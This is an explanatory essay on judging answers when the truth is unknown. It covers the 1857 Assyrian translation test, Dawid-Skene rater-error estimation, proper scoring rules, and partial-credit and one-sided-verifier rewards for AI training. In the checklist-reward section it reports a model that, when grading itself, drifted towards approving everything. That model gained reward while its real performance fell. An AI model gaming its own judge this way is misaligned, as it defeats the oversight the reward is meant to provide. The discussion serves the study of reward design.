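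The system, worked out mostly by the Irish clergyman Edward Hincks and the British officer Henry Rawlinson, looked too flexible to be correct. Torres Torres (2007), in *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme*, counts more than 600 signs. Some stood for whole words. Many stood for syllables, and one sign could stand for several different syllables. Lion and Michel (2007), in *Jules Oppert et le syllabaire akkadien*, cite a sign that can be read as either *ri* or *tal*. Sceptics objected that readers with so much choice could find almost any meaning they liked, and that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script. Scholars had also published conflicting readings of the same names, which added to the doubts.

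Earlier guesswork had also shown how wrong a translation could be. One early translator of the Caillou Michaux, an inscribed stone in Paris, read part of it as describing an army of heaven that gives people vinegar to drink. The stone actually records land that a father gave his daughter as a dowry.

### The sealed translations

In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, the photography pioneer, sent the Royal Asiatic Society a sealed translation of a long inscription of Tiglath-pileser I, who ruled Assyria around 1100 BC. He had worked from an early copy of the text, which the British Museum was about to publish. Henry Rawlinson had announced that he would publish a translation. Talbot pointed out that if other scholars endorsed it afterwards, doubters would attribute their agreement to Rawlinson's authority. If someone translated the text beforehand, without contacting Rawlinson, and the two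 versions matched, doubters would need another explanation.

The inscription suited the purpose because a translator who understood only the gist couldn't have guessed what came next. Its 809 lines, written on an eight-sided clay prism, jump between wars, hunting and temple repairs, and include many names and numbers.

At Rawlinson's proposal, the Society asked him, Hincks and Jules Oppert, a German-born scholar working in France, to send in sealed translations as well. Only Rawlinson translated the whole text. Talbot translated nearly all of it but left out passages he found obscure. Hincks received his copy late and finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert translated 21, using a defective copy he had made himself, and wrote in English, which was not his best language.

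The examiners opened the packets on 25 May, according to CSMC's *The decipherment of cuneiform writing* (2015). The Dean of St Paul's, the historian George Grote and the Egyptologist John Gardner Wilkinson, three of the six committee members, compared the translations. Their job was only to say how far the translations agreed. The Dean and Grote stated that they were not judging how the decipherers had arrived at their system.

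The examiners found the agreement very remarkable, both in general sense and in wording. It was closest between Rawlinson and Hincks, who had studied the script longest. Where the versions differed widely, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful. Wilkinson thought the versions agreed as well as four separate translations of an Egyptian historical text would have. Horace Wilson, the Society's president, compared the versions in detail and concluded that the test had almost settled the sounds of the signs, but that the meanings of many words remained uncertain.

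### Marking the translations

We can now check the translators against a modern edition, Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*. The table gives some of the details that Wilson and Torres Torres compared. A dash means the translator did not reach the passage.

| Detail | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks | Oppert | Modern edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a ruined temple | 641 years | 641 years | 641 years | 641 years | 641 years |
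| Cities captured in Haria | 27 | 25 | – | – | 25 |
| Animals hunted | wild buffaloes | left as *amsi* | wild elephants | – | elephants |
| Objects made after a victory | copper tablets | copper tablets | copper pillar | – | bronze lightning bolts |
| A storm god | Vul | Yem | Iv | Ao | Adad |
| A conquered land | Comukha | Kummikhi | Qummukh | Dummukh | Katmuhi |
| The king's grandfather | Mutaggil-Nabu | Munitsi-Nebo | – | Mutakkil-Nabu | Mutakkil-Nusku |

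The storm god's name is one of the milder failures, though it looks like the worst because the four translators gave four wrong names. The scribe wrote it with a single word-sign, which identifies the god without showing how his name was pronounced. Rawlinson wrote that Vul sends tempests and Talbot that Yem thunders, so both men knew what sort of god he was.

In the last two rows, by contrast, several translators made the same mistake. Three began the conquered land's name with *kum* or *qum* where the modern edition has *kat*, and three put the god Nabu in the grandfather's name instead of Nusku. Either they were relying on the same earlier work or the signs were easy to misread in the same way. In 1857 nobody could tell these shared mistakes from correct readings the translators shared, because nobody had the right answers to check them against.

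Wilson sometimes treated agreement between translators as a sign that they were right, and one short paragraph shows the risk. In the modern edition, the king says that his list of victories leaves out many other campaigns, on which he pursued his enemies by chariot over easy ground and on foot over rough ground. In Talbot's translation, the king captures a city that hasn't paid its tribute. In Hincks's, he pursues foreigners who have withheld theirs, by chariot and on foot. In Rawlinson's, he leaves out many hunting expeditions, on which he pursued game by chariot and on foot. Wilson noticed that Talbot and Hincks both mentioned unpaid tribute, and suggested that a nearby passage about hunting had influenced Rawlinson. Rawlinson was wrong about the hunting, but the paragraph doesn't mention tribute, and only he saw that the king was describing what he had left out.

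Overall, the examiners' ranking has held up. Lion and Michel also consider Talbot's version the furthest from the original, though Talbot was the one who counted the cities correctly. In the account of the hunt, Hincks correctly identified the elephants but wrote that the king killed four, while Rawlinson gave the correct number, ten, but named the wrong animal.

### How independent the translators were

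The four men had not discussed this inscription, but they had been learning from one another for a decade. According to Lion and Michel, they worked closely and wrote so many letters that it is sometimes hard to say who discovered what. CSMC calls them colleagues and rivals who continually exchanged views. They could also read one another's publications. According to CDLI's *The decipherment of cuneiform*, Rawlinson presented a translation of another Assyrian royal inscription, on the Black Obelisk, in January 1850, and Hincks published his own in December 1851. Rawlinson's edition of the Akkadian text from Behistun also appeared in 1851.

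This weakens some of the most impressive evidence. One paragraph lists 39 countries, and the three translators who reached it spelled most of the names identically. But Wilson pointed out that this was partly because they had all adopted the sounds that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed. If one of those sounds had been wrong, everyone who used it would have misread the sign in the same way. The matching names therefore show that the rules were definite enough for different people to apply consistently. This was a good answer to the sceptics who thought the system would allow any reading at all, but it doesn't show that the rules were correct.

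The agreement about meaning is harder to explain away. If the sounds had been mostly wrong, the text would have read as strings of syllables with little recognisable vocabulary or grammar. Each translator would have had to invent a story, and the four stories would have differed widely. The translators were not fully independent, because they shared some vocabulary from earlier work. But a shared word list alone would hardly have produced a coherent account of wars and building works from a long new text.

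Better evidence that the rules were correct came from outside the group. The Old Persian version of the Behistun inscription gave the decipherers names and meanings to check their readings against. Many names in Tiglath-pileser's inscription also resembled names in the Bible and other ancient sources. At the British Museum, Oppert had found tablets from Nineveh on which Assyrian scribes listed the different sounds of a sign, or spelled out in syllables the word that a sign stood for. These lists refuted the objection that no Assyrian could have coped with such a script, because they showed that the Assyrians had also found it difficult and had made reference works to help them.

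The test didn't convince everyone. Ernest Renan, a leading French authority on Semitic languages, had questioned in 1859 whether Akkadian was Semitic at all. In 1861 Oppert complained to Talbot that only four or five members of the French Academy accepted the results, while 34 believed Renan. If most of the 34 were simply trusting him, their agreement added very little to his own opinion, even though they were the majority.

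### Estimating doctors' errors without the right answers

The Society's examiners compared the translations by eye. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses a statistical model to compare doctors' ratings and estimate how often each doctor errs when nobody knows the patients' true condition. In its example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic on a four-grade scale, and one of the five rated every patient three times.

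Treating the most senior doctor's rating as the truth makes the other doctors look worse than they are. If a senior and a junior doctor are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 68% of cases. The junior, marked against the senior, will therefore seem to be right only 68% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's model instead treats every patient's true grade as unknown. Let $p_j$ be the share of patients whose true grade is $j$, and let $e_A(x \mid j)$ be the probability that doctor A gives grade $x$ to a patient whose true grade is $j$. For three doctors, the probability of a particular set of ratings is

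$$P(x, y, z) = \sum_j p_j \; e_A(x \mid j)\; e_B(y \mid j)\; e_C(z \mid j).$$

Multiplying the doctors' probabilities is valid only under *conditional independence*, which means that among patients with the same true grade, one doctor's mistake makes another doctor's no more or less likely. This is a strong assumption, because misleading symptoms may fool every doctor, and a doctor who rates the same patient three times may well repeat a mistake.

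We don't know the patients' true grades or the doctors' error rates, but we can estimate each from the other. The method alternates between finding each doctor's error rates by counting errors against the estimated grades, and using those rates to work out each patient's probable grade.

1. Start with a rough guess about each patient. If four doctors out of five chose grade 2, give grade 2 a probability of 80%.
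2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and use them to calculate how common each grade is and how often each doctor confuses one grade with another.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each grade for every patient. Doctors who seem more accurate now carry more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed ratings at least as probable as before. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. It can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so statisticians usually run it from several starting points.

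Suppose the method estimates that doctor A is right 90% of the time, doctors B and C are right 60% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. A says yes for one patient, and B and C say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these ratings is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If the true answer is no, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. "Yes" is therefore four times as likely as "no", so the method chooses "yes" even though two of the three doctors said no.

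It may seem odd that anyone could discover A's skill without an answer key. The information is in how often each pair agrees. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that A and B are right, and let $g_{AB}$ be how often they agree. If both answers are equally common and each doctor is equally accurate on both, then

$$g_{AB} = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2g_{AB} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

With a third doctor there are three such equations, and combining them gives

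$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{AB}-1)(2g_{AC}-1)}{2g_{BC}-1}.$$

In the example, doctor A agrees with each of the other two in 58% of cases, while B and C agree with each other in only 52%. The formula gives $0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $2a-1$ is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time.

The same problem arises with people who label data for AI systems. PyMC3's *The Dawid-Skene model with priors* uses the model to recover correct labels from annotators of differing skill. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examines how such estimates are affected when errors are not independent. A small example shows how serious the effect can be.

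### Three explanations for 68% agreement

Two doctors give yes-or-no answers about many patients, half of whom have the disease. The doctors agree in 68% of cases. If they err independently and equally often, and each is right with probability $a$, the formula gives $(2a-1)^2 = 2 \times 0.68 - 1 = 0.36$. One solution is that each is right 80% of the time.

But 0.36 has two square roots, so $2a - 1$ could also be $-0.6$. Each doctor would then be right only 20% of the time, and they would still mostly agree because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

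The doctors may also have a common source. Suppose each is right 60% of the time. In one case out of three, both repeat what the same textbook says, which is also right 60% of the time. In the other cases they judge independently, and agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Overall they agree in

$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times 0.52 = 0.68$$

of cases. The three explanations have very different consequences for anyone who relies on the doctors' agreement.

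| Explanation | Each doctor is right | The doctors agree | When they agree, they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and usually right | 80% | 68% | 94% |
| Independent and usually wrong | 20% | 68% | 6% |
| Shared source in one case out of three | 60% | 68% | 65% |

Data from more patients won't show which of the three explanations is right. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, all three predict that both doctors will say yes in 34% of cases, both will say no in 34%, and they will disagree in the other 32%.

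The ratings alone cannot rule out that the doctors are usually wrong. Swapping "diseased" and "healthy" throughout turns a solution in which they are usually right into one in which they are usually wrong, and both would fit the ratings equally well even with a hundred doctors. To choose between them, we can make the modest assumption that trained doctors do better than chance, or use a few cases with a known answer, such as post-mortems.

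The cuneiform translators didn't face this problem, because a word has many possible wrong translations. Suppose each word has 50 wrong translations, and a translator who makes a mistake picks one at random. Two translators who are each right 20% of the time would then agree on only about 5% of words. High agreement would mean either that they were right or that their errors had a common cause.

A common source is harder to rule out, and adding a third doctor can make matters worse. Suppose A and B are the two doctors who share a textbook and are right 60% of the time, and C is an independent doctor who is right 80% of the time. A and B agree in 68% of cases, while C agrees with each of them in only 56%. Someone who assumes that all three err independently will put these figures into the formula and conclude that A and B are right 80% of the time and C is right 60% of the time. This reverses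 the true ranking, even though the mistaken model fits the ratings perfectly.

A fourth doctor, D, would at least reveal that something is wrong. If D is as good as C and also independent, then A and B agree in 68% of cases, C and D agree in 68%, and a doctor from one pair agrees with a doctor from the other in 56%. Four doctors with independent errors could not produce this pattern. But the ratings are symmetrical between the two pairs, so they can't reveal which pair is following the textbook. Finding out requires asking the doctors how they reached their answers or checking some of the cases by other means. The same problem arises in peer prediction, which scores judges, including AI models, by how well their answers predict other judges' answers.

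### Two populations

The example assumed that the doctors were equally good and that half the patients had the disease. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to drop both assumptions by giving two tests to two groups of people. They illustrated this with two tuberculosis skin tests given to pupils in a school district and patients in a sanatorium.

Their idea is to collect as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests divide a group into four categories: both positive, both negative, only the first positive, and only the second positive. The four shares must add up to 100%, so one group gives three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, which are the disease rate and each test's error rates among sick and healthy people. A second group gives three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own disease rate. The six numbers are enough to solve for the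 six unknowns if the groups have different disease rates, each test has the same error rates in both groups, and the tests err independently.

The two doctors who agree in 68% of cases show how this helps. Unless we assume they are equally good, their ratings also fit one perfect doctor and one who is right 68% of the time. Suppose both are actually right 80% of the time, and they examine a second group, in which 10% of people have the disease. Each will say yes for $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2$, or 26%, of the group. If one doctor were perfect, 26% of the group would have to be ill, and the weaker doctor would say yes for about 41%. Since both doctors say yes for 26%, we can rule out this possibility.

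The second group also helps to exclude doctors who are usually wrong, if we know which group is healthier. Doctors who are right 20% of the time would say yes more often in the healthier group. School pupils surely had less tuberculosis than sanatorium patients, so we could have ruled out a test that was positive more often among the pupils.

Hui and Walter's method doesn't remove the problem of a shared source, because it too assumes conditional independence. Suppose the doctors who share a textbook examine the second group, where 10% are ill. Each will say yes for $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4$, or 42%, of patients, and they will again agree in 68% of cases. A statistician who doesn't know the disease rate can explain these ratings perfectly by assuming that the doctors are independent, that each is right 80% of the time, and that about 37% of the group is ill. Only someone who had measured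 the disease rate in another way would notice the mistake.

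## Scoring rules that give credit for near misses

If the right answers eventually become known, a grader can mark each doctor, or each AI model, directly instead of inferring the doctors' accuracy from how often they agree. The grader still has to decide how much credit a wrong answer deserves. It seems sensible to give "nine planets" more credit than "nine billion". But people who know how they will be marked may change what they say, so a grader who rewards closeness may end up rewarding answers that people don't believe.

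### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a weather forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and her employer fines her according to how far her forecast is from what happens. If she reports a probability $q$ of rain, her fine is $1-q$ if it rains and $q$ if it doesn't. Her expected fine is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ if she honestly reports 70%, but only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so the rule gives her a reason to exaggerate.

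Squaring the fines removes this incentive. If her real probability is $p$, the expected fine is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

She can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when $q=p$, so she does best by reporting what she thinks. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's real probabilities gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one.

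The choice of penalty matters even if an AI model has no beliefs. If 70% of claims of some kind are true and the model can't tell which ones, training it with a penalty based on squared error pushes its reported probabilities towards 70%, while a penalty based on absolute error pushes them towards 100%.

A proper scoring rule ensures only that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Nane and Cooke (2024) distinguish rewarding honesty from rewarding quality in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. A forecaster who honestly says 50% every day receives a penalty of 0.25 each time, while one who knows enough to say 90% or 10%, and whose probabilities are accurate, receives an average penalty of 0.09.

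The squared rule is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a question with several possible answers, it adds up the squared errors:

$$B = \sum_i (q_i - v_i)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability reported for answer $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, so a developer would use minus the score as the reward. Someone who is certain that there are nine planets is fined 1 for the probability given to nine and 1 for the probability withheld from eight. The total is 2, and it is also 2 for someone who is certain that there are nine billion.

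### Joyce's defence of ignoring distance

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that a measure of accuracy should ignore how far a wrong answer is from the truth, though he considered a case that is awkward for this view. Suppose Copernicus was as confident that the Earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Both were wrong, because the Moon and other planets pull the Earth slightly off an ellipse, but Kepler was surely closer.

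Joyce agreed that Kepler's beliefs were more accurate, but thought he could explain this without appealing to distance from the truth. Someone who believes in an elliptical orbit will also believe many related truths, such as that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies with the seasons. If we mark each of these beliefs as true or false, Kepler should score higher.

This would remove the need to choose a measure of distance, but if every claim counts equally, it fails for much the same reason as Popper's definition. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, compares someone who thinks there are seven planets with someone who thinks there is one. Since there are eight, the first person is right that there are at least six, but wrong to deny that there are "either one or eight", which the second person gets right. Across all possible claims about the number, the two are right equally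 often.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace suggested in 2006 that some claims should count more than others. "At least six" seems worth getting right, unlike "either one or eight". A weighted sum of proper penalties is still proper, so weighting claims looks like a way to reward both closeness and honesty.

The weights must not depend on which answer turns out to be true, though. Suppose a hospital decides that errors count double when the patient has cancer. A doctor who thinks the probability of cancer is $p$ and reports $q$ then has an expected penalty of $2p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 2p/(1+p)$. If she thinks the probability is 50%, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 67%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* reports a related result by Ben Levinstein. One argument that rational degrees of belief must obey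 the laws of probability still works with fixed weights, but fails if a claim's importance varies with the facts.

### Oddie's proof

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be* (2019), Oddie argued that no choice of weights can fully succeed. He relied on a principle called *proximity*. Under this principle, if someone has spread her probability over several answers and then moves all of it to the one closest to the truth, her score shouldn't get worse.

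A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a report of 0% or 100% gets the full penalty of 1 if it is wrong and no penalty if it is right, while a report of 50% gets a penalty of $i$ either way. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects a penalty of one half for reporting 0% or 100%. A strictly proper rule must give the honest report a lower expected penalty, so $i$ must be less than one half.

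Suppose the weather is hot and rainy, and we score two claims, "hot" and "rainy". One forecaster is certain that it is hot and dry. Another divides her probability evenly between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Each description contains one error, so by proximity the first forecaster should do at least as well as the second. But the first forecaster's penalty is 0 for "hot" and 1 for "rainy", while the second's is $i$ for each claim, and $2i$ is less than 1. The second forecaster therefore does better under any strictly proper rule.

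Oddie proved that the conflict persists under a wide range of weightings of all 15 claims about this weather, if the fines are capped and added up across claims. Removing the cap doesn't help. Rules that combine the fines in some other way might avoid the conflict, but he thought this was unlikely.

Schoenfield replies that proximity is too strong a requirement. A person can care about closeness and other things too, so we should require only that the closer forecast scores better when other things are equal. They aren't equal in the example, because the first forecaster puts all their confidence in one false answer. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also rejects proximity, arguing that overcommitting to one false answer is a kind of inaccuracy. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, likewise defends a unified account of closeness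 and probability against Oddie.

Schoenfield adds a practical argument, based on results by Mark Schervish and Levinstein. Suppose someone can buy a ticket that pays £1 if a certain claim is true, at a random price between nothing and £1. She buys if the price is below her probability $x$. If the claim is false, the ticket is worthless and her average loss is

$$\int_0^x t \, dt = \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

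Someone who is certain of one falsehood loses 50p on average, while someone who gives 50% to each of two falsehoods loses 12.5p on each, or 25p in total. So spreading the probability is less costly, at least for someone who doesn't know which bets she will face.

Oddie is right that a proper score can't measure only closeness to the truth. Reward designers can tolerate this limitation, because the alternative is to reward dishonest reports.

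### The ranked probability score

Dunn recommends a whole family of scores, in which the grader applies some proper rule to each claim and gives more weight to the claims that matter. He doesn't single out one member. For questions about quantities, Schoenfield shows that closeness is rewarded, other things being equal, by squared fines on claims of the form "there are at most $k$". Weather forecasters already use this rule and call it the *ranked probability score*:

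$$\text{RPS} = \sum_k (F_k - O_k)^2.$$

Here $F_k$ is the reported probability that the number is at most $k$, and $O_k$ is 1 if the true number is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. Someone who is certain of nine planets is wrong only about "at most eight", and scores 1. Someone who is certain of nine billion is also wrong about "at most nine", "at most ten" and so on, and scores 8,999,999,992.

The rule also discourages a dishonest move that Schoenfield describes. Suppose a person's evidence gives a 90% chance of eight planets and a 10% chance of one, and rules out every other number. She might be tempted to report the 10% on seven instead of one, because seven is closer to eight. The table compares her expected fines under the ranked probability score and under the same rule without the squares.

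| Report | Expected fine, squared | Expected fine, not squared |
|---|---|---|
| 90% eight, 10% one (honest) | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 90% eight, 10% seven | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100% eight | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without the squares, the fine is the average distance between the reported numbers and the truth. This is a purer measure of closeness, but she can expect a smaller fine if she hides the possibility that there is only one planet.

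Squaring also has a drawback. Suppose the possible answers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the truth is 2. One person is certain of 3, and another gives 50% each to 0 and 3.

| Report | At most 0 | At most 1 | At most 2 | RPS | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on 0, half on 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

To get from the first person's report to the second's, we move half the probability from 3, which is one away from the truth, to 0, which is two away. The score nevertheless improves from 1 to 0.75. An equivalent formula shows why:

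$$\text{RPS} = \text{average distance from the truth} - \tfrac12 \times \text{average distance between two draws},$$

where the draws are two numbers picked independently from the reported probabilities. For the even split this is $1.5 - 0.75$, and for certainty in 3 it is $1 - 0$. The second term is a discount for admitting uncertainty, and in this case it outweighs the loss of closeness. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the report is for. Someone who has to act on it at least learns from the split that the answer is in doubt.

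Which answer counts as closer also depends on which claims matter. A host who expects about fifteen guests and is counting chairs should treat fourteen as a closer estimate than thirteen. But if the host is planning a game for pairs, Schoenfield points out, thirteen is closer to fifteen, because both are odd. In Dunn's example, it is both rainy and windy, and a forecaster gives this combination a probability of 10% and each of the other three 30%. She then rules out "dry and still" and raises the rest in proportion. Her probabilities for rain and for wind both rise from 40% to 57%, so she has improved if those are the claims that matter. But if the most important claim is that rain and wind are either both present or both absent, she has got worse, because her probability for it has fallen from 40% to 14%. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, similarly argues that how to score probabilities depends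 heavily on context when some hypotheses are closer to the truth than others.

The possible answers to many questions don't fall on a number line. In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon proved that for any finite set of answers with distances between them, there is a strictly proper score that respects closeness in a weaker sense than Oddie's. His rule merges each pair of answers in turn and sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer, merged or not, that contains the truth. Pairs of similar answers get more weight, so probability on a near miss earns more credit than probability on an answer far from the truth.

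For example, suppose a patient has bacterial pneumonia, and two doctors each give that diagnosis a probability of 50%. The first gives 40% to viral pneumonia and 10% to a broken rib, and the second does the reverse. If we put the two pneumonias at distance 1 from each other and the rib at distance 3 from both, and weight each pair by $1/(1+\text{distance})$, the first doctor's penalty is 0.35 and the second's is 0.46. But with three or more answers, anyone who gives the truth no probability gets an infinite penalty, so the rule can't rank certainty in "nine" above certainty in "nine billion". McCutcheon left open whether a rule with a maximum penalty could do the same job.

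### Partial credit for AI answers

AI developers have mostly given partial credit through rubrics. They list criteria for a good answer, have a model or a person judge the answer on each one, and add up the results. In HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, doctors assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points, so a bad enough statement can cancel the points from several good ones.

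In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each request into a checklist before training starts, and another model then marks each item as met or not met. All items count equally, so the reward is the share of items met. Suppose a response must have exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". If it does two of these, it gets 2/3, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it nothing.

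They tested the method on instructions like these because a program can check them. The program's results were not used in the training reward, so they were an independent measure of whether the model had improved. Training on checklist rewards raised the model's score on IFEval, a standard test of following such instructions, by up to 11.1 percentage points. The quality of both the checklists and the judging model affected the result.

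In another experiment, the model judged its own responses. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 training steps, while its measured reward rose. The model could raise its reward either by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient judge. The researchers describe the result as a drift towards saying yes to everything. They reduced the problem by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for approving items indiscriminately.

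Dash and colleagues also worked out when a checklist is sure to give a better training signal than a single overall verdict. They took full success as the target, so any reward for an incomplete response counts as an error. Suppose a checklist has ten items and the judge is right about each one 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. A response that meets nine items gets an average reward of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, when it should get zero. Their result guarantees that the checklist is better only if

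$$0.82^2 + \frac{1}{4 \times 10} \le w,$$

where $w$ is how often the overall judge would wrongly accept a failed response. The left side is about 0.70, so the overall judge would have to be very poor. For a response that meets only one item, the average reward is 0.18 and the threshold falls to about 0.06.

By this standard, partial credit misleads most on near misses. That is a fair complaint when the task is to write a program that must run, but a developer may want to give a high reward for a nearly right explanation of how a disease spreads.

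The experiments didn't measure how far a false answer was from the truth. "Nine" and "nine billion" both fail a checklist item such as "gives the correct number of planets", and the Brier score doesn't distinguish between them either. A developer could use several items, such as "within one of the correct number", "within ten" and "within a hundred". That would use the idea behind the ranked probability score, but the experiments didn't test this approach.

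Three other design problems follow from the philosophical results. They too are inferences from how the scores work, not experimental findings.

If a rubric rewards correct content and ignores errors, a model can raise its score by adding guesses, much as in the child's play objection. Suppose an answer contains eight true claims and two false ones, and the model adds twenty guesses, each with a 30% chance of being right. The expected number of true claims rises from 8 to 14, so a grader who counts only those will prefer the longer answer. Subtracting a point for each false claim changes the expected score from 6 to −2. If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses $c$, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being true is above $c/(1+c)$. By setting $c$, the developer can choose how sure the model should be before it asserts something. But negative criteria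 written in advance penalize only the errors that somebody foresaw.

The score for a near miss depends on how the checklist divides the task. A response that has four bullet points, mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel" scores 2/3 on the checklist above, but 3/4 if "exactly three bullet points" is split into "at least three" and "at most three". This is framework dependence again, as in Romero's example of the electrical resistances. Dash and colleagues fix the checklist before training, much as Romero recommends, but a model that writes checklists may still split the easy parts of a task more finely than the hard parts.

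**Compromise answers.** A reward for expected closeness can favour an answer that the evidence rules out, such as "eight" when the number must be seven or nine. The ranked probability score avoids this if the model may report probabilities. Giving 50% each to seven and nine earns a penalty of 0.5 whichever is right, while giving 100% to eight earns a penalty of 1. If the model must give a single number and the penalty is the squared error, "eight" is the best answer. A developer who wants honest answers should therefore ask for the probabilities and choose a compromise afterwards if one is needed.

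### When the truth comes late or never

None of these scores can be computed until the right answer is known. If the answer comes late, a developer can store the model's probabilities and score them when it arrives. A proper rule remains proper despite the delay, but the score can't guide training in the meantime.

Filling the gap with the current opinion of experts makes the scoring rule improper. Suppose a panel gives a claim a probability $r$, the model reports $q$, and the developer calculates the model's expected Brier score as if the panel were right. By the formula for the forecaster, this is $(q-r)^2 + r(1-r)$, which is lowest when the model reports $r$. The rule therefore rewards the model for repeating the panel's view, including the panel's mistakes, even when the model's own probability is different. For example, a model that had worked out in 1860 that people swallow the cause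 of cholera would have lost reward for saying so.

Letting the model supply its own probabilities is worse. Its expected penalty for an honest report is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the model is certain either way. A developer who rewarded low expected penalties would therefore reward overconfidence, much as self-judging rewarded leniency in Dash and colleagues' experiment.

Some answers are easier to confirm than others. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that an undiscovered planet exists beyond Neptune. If the planet exists, astronomers have a 50% chance of finding it within ten years. If it doesn't, they have a 10% chance of ruling it out in that time. A developer who scores only settled questions will score the claim as true with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ and as false with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The model does best by reporting $0.10/0.18$, or about 56%, although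 its evidence supports only 20%.

The developer could correct for this by dividing the fine that applies if the planet is confirmed by the chance of confirming it if it exists, and the fine that applies if it is ruled out by the chance of ruling it out if it doesn't. The expected fine becomes $0.2(1-q)^2 + 0.8q^2$, and 20% is again the best report. This works only if someone can estimate both chances and neither is zero. If nobody could ever rule the planet out, scoring only confirmed answers would reward the model for reporting certainty that the planet exists.

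## Training AI on errors that can be confirmed

Developers can often confirm that one answer is wrong even when they can't confirm that another is right. If a program is meant to sort any list of numbers, one list that comes out in the wrong order proves it faulty, but a thousand correctly sorted lists don't prove it correct, because the next one may fail. Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry. A theory that implies something false must be false, but a theory that implies something true may still be false, since false theories also have true consequences.

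A failed test refutes a claim only if the test is sound. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that translates a model's mathematics into Lean, a proof-checking program. When Lean rejects a translated proof, the error may be in the mathematics or in the translation, and each needs a different repair.

### One-sided checks

A *one-sided check* is reliable when it rejects an answer, but its acceptance shows only that it found no error. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of one-sided check in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, using 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen3 language model.

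For programming problems, the check used the few example tests published with each problem. In the CodeContests problem set, each problem has about two such tests, compared with 12 in the full set of tests. For logic puzzles about who lives in which house, a program checked that the answer had the right format and used only permitted values, but did not test it against the clues. For olympiad mathematics, each model looked for mistakes in its own solutions and was told to reject one only for a specific error that changed the answer.

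The table gives the results before training, with the smaller model first in each pair.

| Problems | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Example tests | 100%, 100% | 65%, 67% | 88%, 83% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Example tests | 100%, 100% | 24%, 26% | 89%, 88% |
| CodeContests (code) | Example tests | 100%, 100% | 21%, 20% | 91%, 91% |
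| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and permitted values | 100%, 100% | 73%, 78% | 35%, 56% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model's own review | 96%, 97% | 46%, 44% | 13%, 9% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because every correct program passes the example tests and every correct puzzle solution has the right format. A model reviewing its own work can reject correct answers, and it did so in a few cases.

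A check can catch most wrong answers and still accept more wrong answers than right ones. The TACO figures imply that about 94% of the smaller model's programs were wrong, or roughly 937 out of every 1,000. The tests caught 824 of these but accepted the other 113 along with the 63 correct programs, so 113 of the 176 accepted programs were wrong.

Many checks err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in AI training. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly fail this way, for example because the model wrote "0.5" and the key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. A developer who trusted only the rejections of such a program would train the model to avoid correct answers.

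### Learning only from rejections

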